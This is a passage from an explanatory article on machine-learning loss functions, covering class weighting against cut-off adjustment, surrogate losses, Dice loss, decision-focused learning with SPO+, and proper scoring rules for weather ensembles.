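| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.49% | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.00% |
| Infiltration (hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.40% | 0.597 | 0.597 | 0.00% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.22% | 0.355 | 0.363 | 2.25% |
| All X-ray classes, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.73% | 0.125 | 0.130 | 4.00% |
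| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.10% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 | 0.969 | 0.94% |

The weighted models did worse than the adjusted models on the weighted loss, even though they were trained to minimise it. In every test except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs had a lower weighted loss than the best weighted run. For pneumonia, the adjusted models had a lower weighted loss after every epoch, or pass through the training data.

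The effect on decisions is less certain. Utility did not change on average for cardiomegaly or infiltration, and it barely changed for cats. The gain was largest for pneumonia, but only about 0.3% of the training X-rays had that label. If the share were similar among the roughly 18,000 test images, there would be about 55 pneumonia cases, each with 99 times the usual weight, so a handful of X-rays could noticeably change the result. The researchers also used each run's best score on the test images at any point in training, which inflates the results for both methods.

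Adjusting the unweighted pneumonia model's outputs is essential, because without the adjustment it did worse than the weighted model on both measures.

### Incentives to choose and incentives to learn

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two effects of a loss function. It determines the best output given what the model already knows about a patient, and how much the loss falls when the model learns more about the patient. Class weights correct the first, moving the best output for a 1% risk to 0.5. But they also change how much the loss falls when the model learns to tell patients apart.

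Suppose that a network cannot yet distinguish patients with a 10% risk from an equal number with a 50% risk. With 99:1 weights, the best outputs for the two groups are 0.92 and 0.99. Both are close to 1, so telling the groups apart reduces the loss relatively little. Suppose that the network also cannot distinguish patients with a 0.1% risk from an equal number with a 2% risk. Under plain log loss, separating the 10% and 50% groups lowers the average loss about 19 times as much as separating the 0.1% and 2% groups (0.102 against 0.0053). With the weights, the ratio falls to about 1.3 (0.383 against 0.300).

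Weighting directs learning towards the cases where accuracy affects the decision. Under a 1% threshold, patients at 10% and 50% risk both need treatment, whereas patients at 0.1% and 2% need different decisions. However, the experiments suggest that weighting also makes the network learn less well. The visual features that separate likely cases from doubtful ones may also help with low-risk patients, and a network may learn them best when the loss rewards it for using them at all risk levels.

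The experiments do not isolate this mechanism, because heavy weights also make training depend on a few examples. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, point out that when a few costly examples dominate the loss, the effective size of the dataset is much smaller than its actual size, and the risk of overfitting grows. This effect could produce the same results on the X-rays without any change in what the loss rewards. It is a weaker explanation for the CIFAR results, because those datasets have as many images of cats or maple trees as of any other class.

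### How far the result generalises

The size of the effect seems to depend on the task. Autor and colleagues report that, on the simpler task of separating pneumonia from everything else, three of them had earlier found a similar difference that was statistically significant but economically small. They suspect the problem grows with the number of classes. Their newer tests cover two kinds of image network and mostly a single, extreme weight ratio, so they do not show what happens at 3:1.

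Tests on business data also favour adjusting afterwards for flexible models. Vanderschueren and colleagues compared the approaches on nine datasets from fraud detection, marketing, customer retention and lending. They measured savings on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than treating every case the same way:

| Training loss and cut-off | Logistic regression | Neural network | Gradient boosting |
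|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, cut-off 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Standard loss, cut-off from costs | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Cost-weighted loss, cut-off 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Cost-weighted loss, cut-off from costs | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

Ignoring the costs gave the lowest savings for all three kinds of model, including gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Using the costs in training and then again in the cut-off is an easy mistake, and for the neural network it gave savings almost as low (0.13, compared with 0.12 when the costs were ignored). In the pneumonia example, combining 99:1 training weights with a cut-off of 0.01 would mean treating everyone with a risk above about 1 in 10,000.

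Logistic regression, the simplest of the three models, was the only one to benefit from costs in training. Dmochowski and colleagues explain why this can happen with a simple model. They prove that, with unlimited data, adjusting the threshold is the best policy if the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. A model that can only draw a straight line between two classes often isn't flexible enough. Moving its threshold slides the line without turning it, but the best line when misses are costly may point in a different direction, which the model can find if errors are weighted during training.

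In a comparison using a linear model with five inputs and records of 1,000 past loan applicants at a German bank, adjusting the threshold earned an average of 3.0 Deutschmarks per applicant and weighting earned 19.8. The standard errors were 18.1 and 14.7 marks, so the averages alone are weak evidence that weighting is better, though a test that compared the methods applicant by applicant favoured weighting. On two small medical datasets, weighting made little difference.

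Changing the training data can help some neural networks too. In *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, Musayev (2026) compared methods for handling rare classes on 45 tasks, 30 of them synthetic. The measure was F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found. One method, SMOTE, adds artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. For a small neural network, tuning the cut-off alone raised F1 by 0.035, while SMOTE with a tuned cut-off raised it by 0.170. For the other three kinds of model, tuning the cut-off alone did better. F1 ignores the consequences of errors, so these results do not show which method would save the most money or lives.

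Musayev also shows that results from one dataset can mislead. On a popular set of credit-card fraud records, tuning the cut-off barely changed the F1 score (−0.002) of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Yet across the 45 tasks, random forests gained more from tuning than any other model, 0.101 on average. The X-ray results may not generalise to other datasets either.

### Weights that fade during training

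In large networks, the loss weights may also stop having any effect as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they had no clear relationship with that number.

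A small model has to get some training examples wrong, and weights determine which ones. A large network can get them all right, so it never has to misclassify a low-weight example to get a high-weight one right. It can keep lowering the log loss by becoming more confident, and the position of its decision boundary eventually depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Earlier theory had established this for simple linear networks, and Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account for deep ones in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

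The effect of weighting can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, compared with the usual three or four. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples of one class from the training data had a lasting effect but left less data to train on.

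Fading probably does not explain the X-ray results. The pneumonia models reached their best scores within ten epochs, and the weighted ones still beat unweighted models without adjustment, so the weights had an effect. But a team that trains for much longer with 99:1 weights and keeps a cut-off of 0.5 may get a model that behaves almost as if it had been trained without them. Reversing the weights with the formula would then make its probabilities worse.

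### When later adjustment fails

A threshold calculated from costs works only if the model's probabilities are accurate near that threshold. If an overconfident network predicts a 0.1% risk for patients whose real risk is 2%, they fall below a 1% threshold and are sent home. Such errors are hard to detect at low probabilities. Among 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 1%, about ten should have pneumonia, but chance could easily produce five or fifteen.

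Designers can use data the model has not seen either to recalibrate its outputs or to search directly for the cut-off with the lowest total cost. The search needs only a good ranking of cases, not accurate probabilities. scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, includes a tool for this search and demonstrates it on loan applications where accepting a bad risk costs five times as much as refusing a good one. When Vanderschueren and colleagues used one cut-off for all cases, searching for it saved about as much as calculating it from calibrated probabilities.

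Tuning the cut-off requires enough examples of the rare class. In Musayev's tests, it raised F1 by 0.120 on average when there were 15 to 40 common cases for each rare one, but by only 0.045 when there were more than 100, plausibly because the data used to choose the cut-off held too few rare cases. Calibration error did not predict how much tuning would help, so a team cannot use it to decide whether to tune.

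Some models don't output enough information to adjust their predictions for the cost of errors. A purchased system may return only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", without a probability. A model trained on squared error to predict arrival times has the same problem, because it outputs only an average. An average of 30 minutes could describe orders that all take about 30 minutes, or a mixture of 20-minute and hour-long orders. A company that wants four in five orders to arrive on time needs to quote a different time in each case, so it has to train the model with quantile loss or use one that predicts the full distribution of times.

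## Losses that stand in for a metric or a decision

Hospitals and delivery companies usually judge a model by a metric, or by the decisions they make with its predictions. Most of these measures, like the five-minute metric for meal deliveries, have no usable gradient, so designers train on a surrogate loss instead. They then need to know when improving the surrogate will also improve the metric or the decisions.

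### Why common metrics give no gradient

Suppose a classifier gives each patient a score s and predicts disease when the score is above zero. Let y be 1 for patients who have the disease and −1 for those who don't. The product y × s, called the margin, is positive for every correct prediction. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin. If training raises a sick patient's score from −2 to −0.1, the model is much closer to the right answer, but its accuracy stays the same.

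F1 has the same problem because it also comes from counts:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. F1 is also harder to split into a loss for each patient, because the value of one correct alarm depends on all the others. With 100 sick patients and no false alarms, finding an 11th case raises F1 by 0.016, while finding a 91st raises it by 0.006.

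Ranking metrics depend only on the order of the results. If a search engine scores an irrelevant page at 2.0 and a relevant one at 1.9, raising the relevant page's score to 1.99 doesn't change the metric, but raising it to 2.01 makes the metric jump because the relevant page now ranks above the irrelevant one.

For accuracy, the usual remedy is a loss that falls steadily as the margin rises. Two common choices are the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), and the logistic loss, log₂(1 + e^(−margin)), which is log loss in different units:

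| Margin | Error count | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 3.07 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

Both losses have a slope where the error count is flat. They are also never below the error count, so a low average loss guarantees a low error rate. For ranking, designers can apply the logistic loss to the difference between a relevant page's score and an irrelevant page's score.

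Sometimes training doesn't need to include the metric. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Optimal Thresholding of Classifiers to Maximize F1 Measure*, showed that if a model's probabilities are accurate, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the model can achieve. A team can therefore train on ordinary log loss and adjust the cut-off afterwards, as it can to account for the cost of errors.

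### What consistency guarantees

A surrogate is consistent for a metric if minimising the expected surrogate loss also gives the best possible value of the metric. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) shows that a convex function of the margin is consistent for accuracy exactly when its slope at a margin of zero exists and is negative. The hinge loss, the logistic loss and the squared loss (1 − margin)² all meet this condition.

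They also bounded the extra error that results from stopping short of the minimum. If the average hinge loss is within 0.01 of its minimum, the error rate is within 0.01 of the best achievable. For the squared loss, the bound is the square root of the gap, so a gap of 0.01 guarantees only an error rate within 0.1 of the best.

Here "lowest possible" and "best achievable" refer to all conceivable prediction rules, not only those the chosen model can represent. With a restricted model, minimising a consistent surrogate can give a terrible answer. Suppose nine sick patients have a test reading of 1, one healthy patient has a reading of 20, and the model predicts sickness when its score, w × reading, is positive, with w as its only parameter. Any positive w classifies nine of the ten patients correctly. But the total hinge loss rises from 10 at w = 0 to 11.1 at w = 0.1, because the healthy patient's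 large reading produces a large penalty. The loss is lowest, at 9.45, when w = −0.05, and the model then classifies all nine sick patients as healthy. A model that could place a cut-off between 1 and 20 would classify all ten patients correctly.

Consistency also applies to one metric at a time. A loss that is consistent for accuracy leads to the wrong decisions when a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, unless designers add cost weights or move the cut-off. Designers also can't tell from consistency how much data training needs, which matters a great deal for decisions.

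### Dice loss in medical scans

Medical image segmentation means marking which parts of a scan belong to an organ or a lesion. The model outputs a probability for each voxel, a three-dimensional pixel. If a lesion fills 1,000 voxels in a scan of a million, a model that marks nothing has an accuracy of 99.9%. Researchers therefore usually measure overlap with the Dice score, which is F1 calculated over voxels. It is twice the number of voxels marked by both the model and the expert, divided by the sum of the numbers each marked. In this example, a model that marks nothing scores 0, and a model that marks 1,000 voxels, 800 of them correctly, scores 0.8.

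Dice loss makes this score smooth by using the model's probabilities in place of its yes-or-no decisions:

Dice loss = 1 − 2 × Σ pᵢgᵢ / (Σ pᵢ + Σ gᵢ)

For voxel i, pᵢ is the model's output, and gᵢ is 1 if the expert marked the voxel and 0 otherwise. Some versions square the terms in the denominator.

The formula balances lesion and background without any class weights. Suppose an untrained model outputs 0.001 for all one million voxels. The outputs sum to 1,000, the lesion has 1,000 voxels and the overlap is 1. The gradient that raises each lesion voxel's output is then 1,999 times as large as the gradient that lowers each background voxel's output. This more than offsets the fact that background voxels outnumber lesion voxels 999 to 1. The gradient ratio falls as the overlap improves.

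Milletari, Navab and Ahmadi (2016) popularised Dice loss in *V-Net*, a paper on finding the prostate in MRI scans. Their network reached an average Dice score of 0.869 with Dice loss and 0.739 with a class-weighted logistic loss, though the comparison covered only one organ and 30 test scans. In *Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation*, Eelbode, Bertels and colleagues (2020) tested six tasks and found that losses built from overlap scores beat both weighted and unweighted cross-entropy when results were judged by overlap.

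Dice loss improves overlap but worsens calibration. Suppose every expert would mark the eight voxels in a lesion's core, and 30% of experts would also mark all four voxels in its rim, while the rest would mark none of the rim. Log loss is lowest when the model outputs 0.3 for each rim voxel. That output gives an expected Dice score, in its smooth form, of 0.91, but an output of 0 raises it to 0.94. If 70% of experts included the rim, an output of 1 would give the highest expected Dice score. Dice loss therefore pushes the outputs for uncertain voxels towards 0 or 1, so a surgeon can't read the result as a map of where the lesion might extend. Mehrtash, Wells and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Calibration and Predictive Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Medical Image Segmentation*, found this overconfidence in trained networks and reduced it by averaging the outputs of several networks.

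Dice loss can also give small structures too much or too little weight. If a model places a cube-shaped lesion one voxel too far to the left, the Dice score is 0.97 for a cube 30 voxels wide and 0.67 for a cube 3 voxels wide. When each scan contains one lesion, Dice loss therefore puts heavy emphasis on the exact edges of tiny ones, where experts may disagree anyway. When a scan contains one lesion of 1,000 voxels and another of 10, a model that segments the large one perfectly and misses the small one still scores 0.995, although a second tumour could change the patient's treatment.

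In a scan with no lesion, the overlap is zero whatever the model outputs, so Dice loss stays at 1 and its gradient is zero. To avoid this, designers usually add a small constant to the top and bottom of the fraction. Many also add cross-entropy to Dice loss, as the widely used segmentation tool nnU-Net does. Cross-entropy gives every voxel a useful gradient, even in empty scans, and pulls the outputs back towards calibrated probabilities. But neither term penalises a missed tumour more than a ragged edge of the same size, so a team that cares about the difference needs a metric that counts lesions.

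### Regret: the cost of a wrong decision

A metric such as Dice still compares predictions with records. Many companies feed their predictions into a calculation that chooses a route, a delivery schedule or a set of investments, and they care about the cost of that choice.

Suppose a driver can take one of two routes, with true costs of 10 and 11. Here are two sets of predictions:

| Predicted costs | Mean squared error | Route chosen | True cost |
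|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 10.5 | 0.625 | Second | 11 |
| 5 and 6 | 25 | First | 10 |

The first set is far more accurate but leads to the worse route. The second is badly wrong about both costs but ranks them correctly.

Regret is the extra cost of the decision taken compared with the best decision in hindsight. If c is the list of true costs, ĉ the list of predicted costs and z*(ĉ) the decision that looks cheapest under the predictions, then

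regret = c · z*(ĉ) − c · z*(c)

The dot means adding up the costs of whatever the decision includes. In the example, regret is 1 for the first set of predictions and 0 for the second. Decision-focused learning means training a prediction model to reduce regret instead of prediction error.

Gradient descent cannot minimise regret directly. Lowering the first prediction from 11 to 10.9 leaves the driver on the second route, so regret stays at 1 and the slope is zero. Regret changes only by jumping when the two predictions cross. With more routes, the possible predictions divide into regions, one for each choice of route, and regret is constant within each region. Liu (2026) points out in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* that averaging over random variation in the true costs doesn't smooth out the jumps. Each route then has an average cost, but a small change in the predictions still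 leaves the choice of route unchanged.

### How SPO+ works

The best-known surrogate for regret is SPO+, which Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, derived for decisions whose total cost is a sum of predicted costs. The formula is

SPO+ loss = 2ĉ · z*(c) − c · z*(c) − (2ĉ − c) · z*(2ĉ − c)

The unusual part is 2ĉ − c, which is the prediction with its error doubled. For the predictions of 11 and 10.5, the calculation goes as follows:

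1. Find the best route under the true costs. This is the first route, which costs 10 and has a predicted cost of 11.
2. Double the errors. The predictions were 1 too high and 0.5 too low, so the exaggerated costs are 12 and 10.
3. Find the best route under the exaggerated costs. This is the second route, at 10.
4. Combine the results: 2 × 11 − 10 − 10 = 2.

The gradient is twice the difference between the routes from steps 1 and 3. It is 2 for the first prediction and −2 for the second, so a step size of 0.1 lowers the first by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2:

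| Step | Predicted costs | SPO+ loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 and 10.5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 10.8 and 10.7 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 10.6 and 10.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.4 and 11.1 | 0 | 0 |

The loss falls at the first step, when regret doesn't move. It also keeps pushing after the second step, when the driver already has the right route, until the predicted gap between the routes is at least half the true gap. For two routes, SPO+ reduces to

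max(0, true gap − 2 × predicted gap)

where the predicted gap is negative if the predictions are in the wrong order. This is the hinge loss again, scaled by the cost of choosing the wrong route. Predictions of 5 and 6 have an SPO+ loss of zero despite their squared error of 25.

SPO+ is never lower than regret. By definition, z*(2ĉ − c) is the decision with the lowest cost under the exaggerated costs, so replacing it with z*(ĉ) in the formula cannot raise the loss. The result is regret plus twice the amount by which the predicted cost of z*(c) exceeds that of z*(ĉ). That amount can't be negative, because z*(ĉ) has the lowest predicted cost. SPO+ is also convex in the predictions, so training a linear model on it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

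Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that SPO+ is consistent for regret under mild conditions. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) strengthened this result by bounding how far regret can be from its minimum when the SPO+ loss is close to its own minimum.

But squared error is consistent for these decisions too. Its best prediction is the average cost of each road given the conditions, and a driver who knows these averages can find the route with the lowest expected cost. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, note that absolute error lacks this property because its best prediction is the median. With unlimited data and a model that can represent anything, SPO+ and squared error lead to equally good routes, so any advantage of SPO+ has to come from the limits of the model.

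Liu gives an example of how those limits matter. One route always costs 1, and the other's cost depends on a measurement x, such as the weather. The true relationship is curved, but the model has to be a straight line. The line with the lowest squared error fits the data well overall, but it puts the switch between routes at x = 4 instead of about x = 1. A line with a much worse fit puts the switch in the right place. The decision depends only on whether the predicted cost is above or below 1, so accuracy far from the correct switching point doesn't improve it.

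### Measured gains and training costs

Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems*, compared several losses on three tasks. One used randomly generated planning problems with 150 variables. Another was a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable of 300 items without exceeding several capacity limits, with Californian house prices as the values. The third was finding the cheapest path across a 5 × 5 grid. All the models were linear, and each figure is an average over five runs. The researchers measured regret as a share of the total cost or value of the decisions:

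| Task | Regret, squared error | Regret, SPO+ | Regret, LAVA | Training time, SPO+ | Training time, LAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 0.136 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 180.2 s | 5.8 s |
| Knapsack | 0.103 | 0.082 | 0.086 | 303.3 s | 9.8 s |
| Shortest path | 0.144 | 0.052 | 0.060 | 18.6 s | 13.0 s |

SPO+ cut regret by 89% on the random problems, 64% on the shortest paths and 20% on the knapsack. The two largest gains come from artificial data. The researchers generated costs from an eighth-degree polynomial and used a linear model to predict them. This is common practice in the field, but it guarantees the kind of poor fit that SPO+ handles well. The knapsack result, on real house prices, is probably a better guide to what a company would gain.

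Training on squared error took under 0.05 seconds. SPO+ is slow because every update must find the best decision under the exaggerated costs for every example in the batch. On a small grid this takes moments, but a large scheduling problem can take minutes to solve once. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson, 2025) points out that teams also spend this time when they validate and tune the model.

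Several newer methods avoid most of these calculations. Berden and colleagues' method, LAVA, compares the best decision with its immediate neighbours, the feasible decisions one small swap away. It penalises the model whenever the predictions make a neighbour look better. The neighbours don't depend on the predictions, so LAVA can list them once before training. It was slowest on shortest-path problems, where listing the neighbours is difficult. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues re-solve the problem only occasionally. In between, they reuse the solution's dual values, which measure how much a little more of each scarce resource, such as space in the knapsack, would improve the result.

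Wan and Liu's method does not require solving the optimisation problem during training. They observed that doubling every predicted cost never changes the best decision, and that mistakes matter more when the true costs are large. Their loss therefore trains the model to predict only the relative sizes of the costs, and gives more weight to examples where the costs are high. On the shortest-path task, training was 4 to 100 times faster than with other decision-focused methods. Its regret was lower than that of the other methods when a linear model fitted the data well, and similar when the fit was poor.

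A more flexible model is another way to deal with a poor fit. In the published version of the SPO+ paper, Elmachtoub and Grigas found that linear models trained on SPO+ tended to beat random forests, even when the true relationship was highly nonlinear. This result is useful to companies that need a simple, explainable model, but it doesn't show that SPO+ would beat a well-tuned neural network trained on plenty of data.

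### Decisions that need more than an average

SPO+ and squared error rely on the total cost being a simple sum of the predicted quantities, but in stock ordering it isn't. Suppose a shop buys newspapers for 3 each, sells them for 10 and throws away the rest. Each missed sale loses a profit of 7 and each unsold paper loses 3, so the shop should order enough to meet demand on 70% of days. It can predict that order quantity with quantile loss and doesn't need a decision-focused method.

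Such shortcuts don't always exist. Liu cites work on shops that order several products together, where no single forecast of demand leads to the best order. The shop then needs to forecast the whole distribution of demand.

Average regret can also hide rare disasters. In *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026) adapt SPO+ to reduce the average regret in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%, by giving more weight to the training examples with the highest losses. They suggest using it for emergency vehicles, but one of their examples shows that minimising the worst regret can pick the wrong route for an ambulance. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 40 minutes on nine days out of ten and 5 minutes on the tenth, when a fast tunnel is open. Always taking A means a regret of 25 minutes on tunnel days, while always taking B means a regret of 10 minutes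 on ordinary days. Minimising the worst regret therefore favours B, although patients would be better off with A, because B is slower on average (36.5 minutes) and has the longer worst-case journey. Regret measures the distance from the best choice in hindsight, so a service that cares about the longest journeys should minimise journey time instead.

### When ordinary prediction does better

If the model can represent the true relationship, training on prediction error usually gives better decisions from the same amount of data. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compared fitting a model before optimising against fitting it directly to the decision. They proved that, with enough data, fitting first gives lower regret when the model is correctly specified and higher regret when it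 is misspecified. Wan and Liu cite a similar result for squared error in problems like the route example.

Liu attributes this to the decision loss discarding information. After every journey, the cost of each road is known, and squared error uses all of this information. Regret uses only whether the predictions led to the right route. SPO+ uses more, but in the worked example the model trained with it stopped learning at predictions of 10.4 and 11.1, both still slightly wrong. Discarding information does no harm if it could never affect the decision, but slows learning if the model could have used it to learn the true pattern.

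Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, measured how much the fit matters. They trained linear models to predict road costs on a 5 × 5 grid, with true costs that followed polynomials of increasing degree. They then tested the same models on a different journey across the grid, between the other two corners. The figures show how much more the chosen routes cost than the best ones:

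| Degree of true relationship | Same journey, squared error | Same journey, SPO+ | New journey, squared error | New journey, SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.135% | 0.120% | 0.14% | 9.38% |
| 4 | 1.97% | 0.76% | 1.95% | 22.1% |
| 6 | 6.56% | 2.28% | 6.53% | 29.0% |
| 8 | 15.4% | 4.4% | 14.0% | 43.4% |

On the journey used in training, SPO+ barely changed regret when the relationship was close to linear, but cut it by more than two-thirds when the relationship was furthest from linear. On the new journey, squared error did about as well as before, while SPO+ did far worse at every degree. Squared error trains a model to predict the cost of each road, whereas SPO+ trains it to choose roads for one particular journey, and those choices can be wrong for another.

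Lee and colleagues' own method removes the parts of the prediction error that cannot affect the decision. On the new journey, it did better than SPO+ but worse than squared error (21.4% at degree 8). LAVA did worst, at 123.4%.

SPO+ sometimes keeps its advantage over squared error when the decision changes. When Lee and colleagues trained models for a knapsack that could hold half the total weight of the items and then cut its capacity to 30%, SPO+ still had less than half the regret of squared error at degree 8 (1.98% against 4.25%). When they raised the capacity to 90%, squared error was slightly better (2.73% against 3.07%). A ranking of items by value probably transfers better to a smaller knapsack than a preference for certain roads does to a new journey. A delivery company that serves different addresses every day is in a situation more like the new journey, so it should test any decision-focused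 model on routes outside the training data before relying on it.

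## Rewarding honest uncertainty

One forecast often serves many decisions. If the chance of frost is 20%, a fruit grower may light heaters while a road crew stays at home, because they face different costs. A loss built around the grower's decision wouldn't suit the crew, but an accurate probability lets each apply their own threshold. To get accurate probabilities, designers can train a model with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score when the forecast matches the true probabilities.

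### Why the Brier score favours the true probability

The Brier score is squared error applied to a probability. If q is the reported probability and a is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is (q − a)², and lower is better. When the true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The reported probability q affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. If the chance of rain is 70%, reporting 0.7 gives an average score of 0.21, reporting 0.5 gives 0.25 and reporting 1 gives 0.30.

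A right-or-wrong score gives the forecaster no such reason to be honest. Suppose it awards one point when the report falls on the correct side of 0.5. If the chance of rain is 70%, every report above 0.5 earns 0.7 points on average, so reports of 70% and 100% do equally well. Scoring the distance between report and outcome, where lower is better, is worse because it rewards exaggeration. The average distance is 0.42 for a report of 0.7 but 0.30 for a report of 1.

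The Brier score also separates useful forecasts from ones that are merely calibrated. A calibrated model that gives every meal order a 20% chance of lateness scores 0.16. A model that correctly gives half of the same orders no risk and the other half a 40% risk gets a better score of 0.12.

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalises confident mistakes far more than the Brier score does. If a forecast gives an event a 0% chance and the event happens, the loss is 1 under the Brier score and infinite under log loss.

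### Why squared error blurs weather maps

Many machine-learning weather models output a single map and train on squared error. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 100 km/h to one of four towns, all equally likely, and leave the other three calm:

| Forecast | Average squared error, summed over the towns |
|---|---|
| 100 km/h at one town, calm elsewhere | 15,000 |
| Calm everywhere | 10,000 |
| 25 km/h everywhere | 7,500 |

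The first forecast is perfect a quarter of the time. Otherwise its error is 10,000 for missing the storm where it struck, plus another 10,000 for predicting a storm where there was none. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast of no storm has an error of only 10,000, and a forecast of light wind everywhere has the lowest average error, even though that certainly won't happen.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much blurring to expect. Let the real weather vary with a standard deviation of 1, and let the forecast vary with a standard deviation of σ and have a correlation of ρ with the real weather. Then

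mean squared error = σ² + 1 − 2σρ

The error is lowest when σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, a forecast with realistic variation has an error of 1, which is no better than a flat map of average conditions. A forecast with half the natural variation has an error of 0.75.

Small features are harder to predict than large ones, especially many days ahead, so they fade from forecasts first. GraphCast, a 2023 Google DeepMind model, has grid points a quarter of a degree apart, about 28 km at the equator. But in its five-day forecasts, waves 1,250 km long have a quarter less energy than in nature, and shorter waves lose more. In a forecast starting five days before Hurricane Ian's peak in 2022, GraphCast placed the storm within about 125 km of its true position but made it much too weak.

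### A loss that keeps storms sharp

Subich and colleagues changed the loss so that flattening a map no longer helps. They split each map into waves of different lengths. For each wavelength, let A be the strength of the forecast's waves, B the strength of the real ones, and r a measure of how well the two line up, with 1 meaning perfectly. Squared error is then the sum over all wavelengths of

(A − B)² + 2AB(1 − r)

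The second term is the penalty for putting features in the wrong place. A model can reduce it by learning where the features go, or simply by making A small. The new loss replaces AB with the larger of A² and B²:

(A − B)² + 2 max(A², B²)(1 − r)

The second term now doesn't shrink when the forecast's waves become weaker than the real ones. With B = 1 and r = 0.5, squared error is lower for half-strength waves (0.75) than for full-strength ones (1), while the new loss is lower for full-strength waves (1) than for half-strength ones (1.25).

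Fine-tuning GraphCast on this loss took about 26 GPU-days, compared with roughly a GPU-year to train similar models from scratch. On weather from 2022, the fine-tuned model largely stopped underestimating the strength of tropical cyclones and predicted their positions as well as before.

Subich and colleagues report that the model's effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures measure different faults. The original model has too little detail below 1,250 km, while in long forecasts the new one has too much below 160 km, in the form of noise. A sharp map also shows only one possible outcome, so it doesn't give someone deciding whether to evacuate a town the odds they need.

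### Scoring a range of outcomes

Forecasters usually express the odds with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one way the weather could develop. If the storm hits a town in 15 of 50 forecasts, the town's estimated risk is 30%.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges an ensemble's forecast of one quantity at one place. It extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities. For every possible wind speed, it takes the forecast probability that the wind will stay at or below that speed, calculates the Brier score, and adds up the results. For an ensemble, this works out as

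CRPS = average distance from members to outcome − ½ × average distance between members

Suppose a town has an even chance of 100 km/h winds or calm. If every ensemble member predicts 50 km/h, the distance to the outcome is always 50 and the members don't differ, so the score is 50. If the model draws each member independently from the true odds, the average distance to the outcome is still 50, but the members are also 50 apart on average, and subtracting half of that lowers the score to 25. Without the second term, both ensembles would score 50 on average.

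Ordinary CRPS is biased when an ensemble is small, as it usually is in training. The "fair" version removes this bias by averaging the second distance only over pairs of different members. But in a two-member ensemble, if one member matches the outcome exactly, the fair score is zero wherever the other member lies. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) therefore used a training loss that mixed 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS.

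### Results from ensemble weather models

AIFS-CRPS is a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Lang and colleagues compared its 50-member forecasts from February to September 2024 with those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. AIFS-CRPS was 5–20% better for most measures of the upper air, including wind and temperature, and its maps had no visible blurring even ten days ahead.

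In the stratosphere, AIFS-CRPS was often less accurate than the physics-based system, probably because the loss weights each level of the atmosphere by its pressure, so errors in the thin air high up add little to it. Its rainfall forecasts were better than the physics-based ones for about eight days but worse towards the end of the 15-day range. For some quantities, the ensemble members differed too much. Lang and colleagues suspect that the starting conditions are the cause, because they were taken from the physics-based system and include extra variation that AIFS-CRPS may not need.

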